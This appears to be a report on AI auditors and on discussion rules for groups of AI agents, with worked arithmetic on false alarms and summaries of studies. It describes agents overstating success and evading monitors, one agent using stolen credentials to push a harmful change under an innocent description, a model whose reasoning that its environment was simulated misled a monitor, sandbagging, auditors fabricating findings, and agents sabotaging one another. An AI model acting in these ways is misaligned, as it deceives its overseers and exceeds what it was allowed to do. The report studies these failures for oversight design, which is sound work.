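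Sonnet raised at least a minor objection to 59.1% of the defective programs, compared with 34.5% for the other auditor, but it often judged the problem too minor to block the program. This apparent leniency could be favouritism or just a higher threshold for blocking anyone's work. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to give both auditors programs from both companies and compare the auditors at the same rate of false alarms.

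### Why most flags can be false

Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 2% are bad. That rate is realistic, since *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success in about 2% each of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. If the auditor catches 98% of the 200 bad transcripts, it flags 196 of them. If it also wrongly flags 3% of the 9,800 harmless ones, it raises 294 false alarms. Only 196 of its 490 flags, or 40%, are correct.

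The share depends heavily on how common bad conduct is:

| Bad transcripts | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 270 | 78% |
| 2% | 196 | 294 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 300 | 3% |

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives the same ratio for Hall and Thompson's study, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found a similar pattern when an AI judge checked 855 cases for breaches of confidentiality. The judge caught 61 of the 62 breaches but also raised 95 false alarms, so 39% of its flags were right.

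An auditor like this is still useful if people can check its flags. They would read 490 transcripts instead of 10,000 and miss four bad ones. A second auditor with the same error rates could narrow the list to 192 correct flags and about nine false alarms, but only if its errors were independent of the first auditor's. A copy of the same model might repeat most of the 294 false alarms.

The auditor can also estimate how common bad conduct is without identifying every case. It flags 4.9% of transcripts, so the share that are bad is

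(4.9% − 3%) / (98% − 3%) = 2%.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. If the auditor actually flagged 4% of harmless transcripts, the same formula would give about 3%. A developer therefore needs a human-labelled sample of the kind of work the auditor will read. Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad conduct is, but not suitable where nearly every case must be caught.

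Training can reduce false alarms, though a badly chosen reward increases them. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded auditors for concerning findings, and then for identifying a hidden behaviour planted in the model under investigation. The auditors learned to fabricate alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Rewarding the better of two investigations was more effective, but the researchers also had to include models with nothing to find to keep false alarms low.

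### Auditors that adopt the agent's point of view

Wijk and colleagues relied on AI auditors to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, because they had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to find some of these errors and expect that others remain. They think people with enough time would have avoided most of them, but no human team could have read so much in six days.

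The auditors also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change with an innocent description. A second auditor thought the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from "the board". Semafor points out that this was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. The group's approval of its own conduct had influenced a supposedly independent check.

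Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested its monitors on incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that the internet it was using was simulated, which led a monitor to judge its actions harmless. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) reports that the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

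In METR's tests, by contrast, access to an agent's reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging. A developer could run the auditor both with and without the reasoning and investigate anything it flags in either run, though this would produce more false alarms.

Auditors who read transcripts one at a time also miss failures that are visible only across several, as Stein, Brown and colleagues note in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. At the clinic, either coder's transcript would look harmless on its own.

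Human readers can make up for some of these weaknesses. In an exercise that Anthropic described in January 2026, a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that committed sabotage and cleared two harmless ones. The person found the decisive evidence against two of the three sabotaging models by reading the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

### Access, independence and power to stop the work

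An auditor can find only what is in the material it receives. Wijk and colleagues began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They substantially revised their report after receiving 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search, and they could never run the main model involved. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

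Even preparing material for an outsider can reveal what an internal search missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorized access and reported three incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then ran an initial scan of 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, but found no further incidents of similar severity.

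Auditors find it harder to stay independent when they need a company's invitation. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 in free computing credits, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They also acknowledge that they worried their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an auditor with a guaranteed right of access would have less reason to worry.

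An auditor that only reads transcripts afterwards cannot stop the harm they record. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. A check's power should depend on how often it is wrong. CrossAudit, the system tested in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, blocks work that fails a fixed check, whatever the AI auditor concludes. If only the AI auditor objects, the project's settings determine whether the system blocks the work or refers it to a person.

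The clinic could reasonably let the password test block a deployment by itself, because any log the test can open is a leak. An AI auditor with the same power and a 3% false-alarm rate would block about one in 33 harmless changes, so the clinic might instead have it pause the deployment until a person has checked the folder.

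## Rules that protect and limit challenge

Even with outside tests and auditors, a member of the group has to think of the test or notice that an approved change is dangerous. Developers can make this more or less likely through the rules of discussion, which set what agents learn about one another, whether one of them has to object, what they write down and when they must call a person.

### Hiding who said what

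In an ordinary peer debate, the program uses labels to show each agent which answer is its own and which come from others. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) removed these labels and showed each agent its last answer and a peer's in random order.

The reason for doing this comes from an extension of the same researchers' earlier model, in which an agent adds weight to every answer it reads. Labels can change how much weight it adds. When an agent disagrees with one peer, its chance of switching minus its chance of keeping its answer is

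[(*b*ₚ − *b*ₒ) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₒ)] / *S*,

where *b*ₚ and *b*ₒ are its existing weights on the peer's answer and its own, *w*ₚ and *w*ₒ are the weights it adds for each, and *S* is the new total. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on its own answer and 2 on the peer's. If each answer adds 1, the agent keeps its own with a probability of 4/7, or 57%. If the peer's answer adds 3 because of its label, the agent switches 56% of the time, although it has read no better argument. Without labels, *w*ₚ and *w*ₒ should be equal.

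Labels made agents favour the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. On medical questions, agents built on Qwen-32B switched to a peer's answer in 80% of disagreements when labels were present and 51% when they were absent. Without labels, agents that were right gave up their answers to a wrong peer 64% less often, but agents that were wrong corrected themselves 15% less often when the peer was right. These figures cover single revisions and don't measure the accuracy of the group's final vote.

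Anonymity could also hide useful expertise. The experiment was a weak test of this, because agents assigned the role of a doctor were no better at the medical questions than general assistants. Removing the label is also different from removing the answer, since a small Qwen model switched to the majority's answer far more often when Ni and Zou hid its first answer completely.

Telling an agent how many others hold a view can do more damage than telling it who they are. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 400 questions that it answered confidently when alone, this time showing it other models' arguments for a wrong answer.

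| What the agent read | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Three named models and a line stating that all agree | 75.75% |
| The same arguments without names, with that line | 81.0% |
| The same arguments without names or that line | 35.75% |
| Two named models that are wrong and one that is right | 5.25% |

A program that hides names but announces a unanimous vote therefore keeps much of the pressure to conform.

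Group labels also affect how often models adopt their peers' wrong answers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that 12 models adopted a unanimous wrong answer 13.3% of the time when peers had no label, 16.7% when peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even the labels "blue" and "green" produced the effect. Reasoning step by step halved the unlabelled rate and removed most of the differences between groups. According to *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), hiding individual names made no difference to favouritism in 11 of 15 models while group labels stayed visible, but favouritism nearly vanished when both were hidden. A developer who wants agents to be anonymous therefore has to remove team and company labels as well as names.

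Anonymity does not guarantee a good discussion. In the Delphi method, people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports negative results from three versions of this method for agents.

### Giving one agent the job of objecting

A developer can also instruct one agent to object, the way a human group appoints a devil's advocate. On HiddenBench, one such agent more than doubled accuracy, but adding a second made the results worse.

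*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested an assigned critic in groups of medical agents. The critic looked for weak reasoning and overlooked diagnoses, and objected more forcefully when the others agreed quickly. Groups built on GPT-4o answered 36% of a set of hard questions correctly without the critic and 50% with it. In cases of medium difficulty, the critic cut the share that agents settled without discussion from 61.8% to 17.1%. A critic that did not adjust its tone raised accuracy only to 45%.

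A single GPT-4o agent that revised its own answers scored 41% on the same questions, so a good part of the critic's benefit did not require a group. On another set of questions, the single agent scored 34.2%, compared with 28.8% for the group with a critic.

The single dissenter in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment had a much larger effect, but that dissenter was always right, whereas an assigned critic has to find the error first. Stating the right answer without giving reasons achieved 80% to 90% of the effect. Soffer and colleagues found no such benefit from an ally in the majority's own group. When the majority belonged to the agent's group and the ally to another, conformity rose to 21.4%. Soffer and colleagues used larger majorities and more models, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, a critic labelled as an outsider could make a group more committed to its mistake.

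Critics also differ in how often they are wrong. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer of medium ability from a different model family raised accuracy by 12 percentage points without making any right answers wrong. A model that reviewed its own work caught more errors, but it also rejected 35% of its right answers and did not raise accuracy significantly. The weakest reviewer changed none of the 100 final answers and doubled token use.

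A poor critic can do harm as well as waste effort. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) examines agents that search for good settings for a machine-learning system. The largest loss from adding a critic was about fifty times the largest gain possible with even an ideal critic. That ratio is specific to a task with little room for improvement, and the possible benefit is much larger when a critic might prevent a leak of patients' records.

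Changing the critic's style doesn't solve this for every task. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) compares six styles of critic for cleaning up data. A constructive critic improved error detection by 27.2 points but was among the worst at helping agents produce corrected data. For example, a critic may ask whether a value appears in the original table. That question helps catch invented values, but it also leads the critic to reject every correct attempt to fill in a missing value.

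### Limiting who reads whom

An agent that reads fewer colleagues has fewer chances to copy their mistakes. For deployment, Reid and colleagues recommend that developers have agents give their first answers without seeing anyone else's, vary the order in which agents speak, and shorten the history each one reads. These recommendations do not come from a test of all three measures together. Choi and colleagues note that several earlier studies found sparse networks, where each agent reads only some of the others, better than networks where every agent reads all the others.

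An objection also has to reach someone who will act on it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compares two ways of organising agents on hard mathematics problems. In one, a separate reviewer sent comments to the agent solving the problem. In the other, an open discussion, all the agents read what the others wrote and had to approve the answer again before submitting it. The separate reviewer's warnings were right 86% of the time, compared with 64% in open discussion. Open discussion still produced more right answers, because a correct warning was more likely to change what the group submitted.

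Forcing the solver to acknowledge each warning lowered accuracy. Putting the warning into the material the solver was working from helped but did not close the gap. At the clinic, the other agents agreed with the tester, but the coordinator still deployed the change because the reviewer's approval stood. A rule that a new objection cancels earlier approvals would address this directly, but each objection would then require another review.

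Developers also choose how a program presents peers' messages to an agent. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests with three of four peers wrong, the agent abandoned its right answer 12.75% of the time when the program presented the messages as a user's words, and 60.25% of the time when it presented them as the agent's own earlier output. The main tests used one small model, but a developer can check for this effect without changing which agents talk to each other.

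### Recording why a view changed

Developers can limit what agents read and still not know why an agent changed its position. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents keep an explicit record of the claims that guide their actions, with each claim linked to its evidence and source. In the paper, a "belief" is a stored claim that affects what the system does, whether or not a language model believes anything. A component called a cognitive firewall would limit or reject changes that have little supporting evidence and show signs of manipulation.

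Suppose the clinic's record contains the claim "this change is safe", with approvals from the reviewer, the tester and the coordinator. If the reviewer relied on the tester's report and the coordinator relied on the reviewer, all three approvals depend on one set of tests. None of the three tried to open the folder with the monitoring firm's password. Readers could see this if the record showed what each approval relied on, not just how many there were.

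Li and colleagues propose this design and argue for it, but they do not establish how much harm it would prevent. They acknowledge that false alarms, scale and misuse are practical problems. Agents can also give misleading reasons. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites work in which agents that agreed had inconsistent reasons, and their justifications concealed deference to others. Recording things that someone can check, such as which file an agent opened, would therefore be safer than relying on the agent's explanation of why it was persuaded.

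### A duty to call a human

A record helps only if someone reads it in time. A developer could require any agent that finds a serious danger to tell a named person, even if the rest of the group disagrees. Unlike a veto, this rule leaves the decision to that person. The rule would also have given agents on OpenAI's message board a clear alternative to asking their peers for permission.

The closest evidence comes from Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, where requiring coders to report safety concerns to a managing agent did not reliably make the program safer. A person might respond better than that manager, but no reporting rule helps when agents fail to notice the harm, and ordinary teams discovered it in only about 27% of runs. A fair test would give some teams a working way to reach a person and require them to use it, then compare how much harm they and other teams did and how many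 needless reports they made.

The person's time is also limited. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents, though this is an opinion rather than a measurement. If each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had sent one report a day and each report took five minutes to read, reading them all would have taken 100 hours a day. A program could group reports about the same danger, which would help most when the agents are copies of one model and notice the same things.

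### Why one level of trust cannot serve

These rules all affect how readily agents believe one another. Making agents generally more trusting or more sceptical would be simpler, but Anthropic warns that more trust also helps liars, and more scepticism also silences a lone member who is right.

Suppose an agent hears 100 lone reports that contradict the majority, of which 50 are true and 50 are false. If it believes 80% of them at random, it rejects 10 true reports and accepts 40 false ones. If it believes 20%, it rejects 40 true reports and accepts 10 false ones. It makes 50 mistakes either way. Now suppose it can check each report, and 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones pass. If it believes only those that pass, it rejects 5 true reports and accepts 10 false ones, for a total of 15 mistakes.

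A fixed level of trust works well if nearly all such reports are true, but false reports will probably become more common once liars learn that agents believe everything.

Anthropic points out that human institutions make trust conditional. Courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Markets draw on information that many people hold privately, and traders who manipulate others risk their reputations. In peer review, an editor can weigh an author's claims against a dissenting reviewer's. These arrangements change what people gain from honesty and give others a way to correct misplaced trust, without making anyone a better judge of truth.

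AI agents, in Anthropic's words, have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to", and no colleagues who remember them. Giving them these things is difficult. For example, a bad reputation has little effect if a new copy of the agent can start with a clean record, so a developer might have to attach the record to the model and its role. Reputation also seems to conflict with anonymity, though a program could keep the record and use it to weight votes without showing agents any names.

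Rewards for a good reputation could make conformity worse. In Bito and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 hardly responded to having its name on its vote, but conformed much more when the prompt added that votes would count in a later evaluation. The task had no right answer, so the model could not improve its evaluation by being accurate. A reputation system would need to reward agents for having been right, including when no other agent agreed with them, so someone would have to find out later who was right.

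### What challenge becomes without rules

Anthropic tested an extreme case of agents opposing one another without an agreed procedure. It told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. It based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. No instruction was harmful in itself, but the agents could not all carry out their instructions, and each could undo the others' work.

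Agents built on every model resorted to sabotage, but 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly ended within two hours, while dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 remained unresolved. Some conflicts ended only because all but one agent gave up. So the choice of model matters a great deal even when the group has no rules. But Anthropic warns that a more capable model does not necessarily cooperate better and can use force sooner, as some Mythos 5 agents did before agreeing to a truce.

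Anthropic suspects that a peaceful outcome depends partly on whether a model anticipates how others will react and stops to ask a person when it should. Better discussion alone could not have settled which user's instruction should prevail, because none of these agents had the authority to decide. A developer could forbid agents to interfere with one another's access, and could freeze the shared program until a named person chooses a language. The experiment compared models rather than rules, so it does not measure how much this would help. The drawback is that the three agents might wait all night for someone to answer a message.

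### Dividing powers

It is harder to name that person when the agents work for different people or companies. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) considers agents that bargain and compete on their owners' behalf. Baronchelli expects that a few large platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli prefers an arrangement like that of markets, in which different institutions hold different powers. The proposed test is whether a person harmed by what many agents did together can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

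A person who tells an agent to buy a bicycle has authorised that purchase, but nobody has authorised the going price that results from thousands of such purchases. In an experiment by Baronchelli and colleagues, agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as a partner. Groups sometimes came to favour one name heavily, although agents tested alone had no such preference.

People may also fail to notice that they got a worse deal. Baronchelli describes a marketplace in which Claude agents traded for 69 Anthropic employees. People with a weaker model earned less as sellers and paid more as buyers, but rated their deals about as fair as others did. In two simulated runs, the stronger agent sold a broken folding bike for $65 and the weaker one sold the same bike for $38. A right to complain would do little for the seller with the weaker agent, who never sees the other price. Someone who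 can compare everyone's deals would have to look for the harm.

The same approach can apply inside one team. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) treats historical political institutions as possible designs for groups of agents, because each institution had to settle who proposes, who reviews, who executes and how errors are corrected. At the clinic, the coders could propose changes, the password test could block them, a safety lead could repair them, and a person outside the team could hear appeals against the lead.

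One objection is that every check slows the work. If four checks each independently stop 5% of harmless changes, together they stop about 19%. Another objection is that when four parties could each have prevented a leak, each can blame the other three. This is a serious worry because, in Srinivasan and colleagues' study, giving all eight coders responsibility for the whole program did not reliably make it safer.

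Powers can be divided without giving everyone the same power. The password test checks whether the firm can open the folder, and the person hearing appeals decides whether the lead was wrong to overrule a coder. Giving each question one owner makes it easier to find out who failed. Problems can still arise between the owners' areas, as the clinic's leak did, so at least one owner has to be responsible for how the pieces fit together. The clinic can limit the delay by keeping the slower checks for changes it cannot undo. For example, it can change the colour of the booking button at once but wait for a person to check any change to who can read patients' names.
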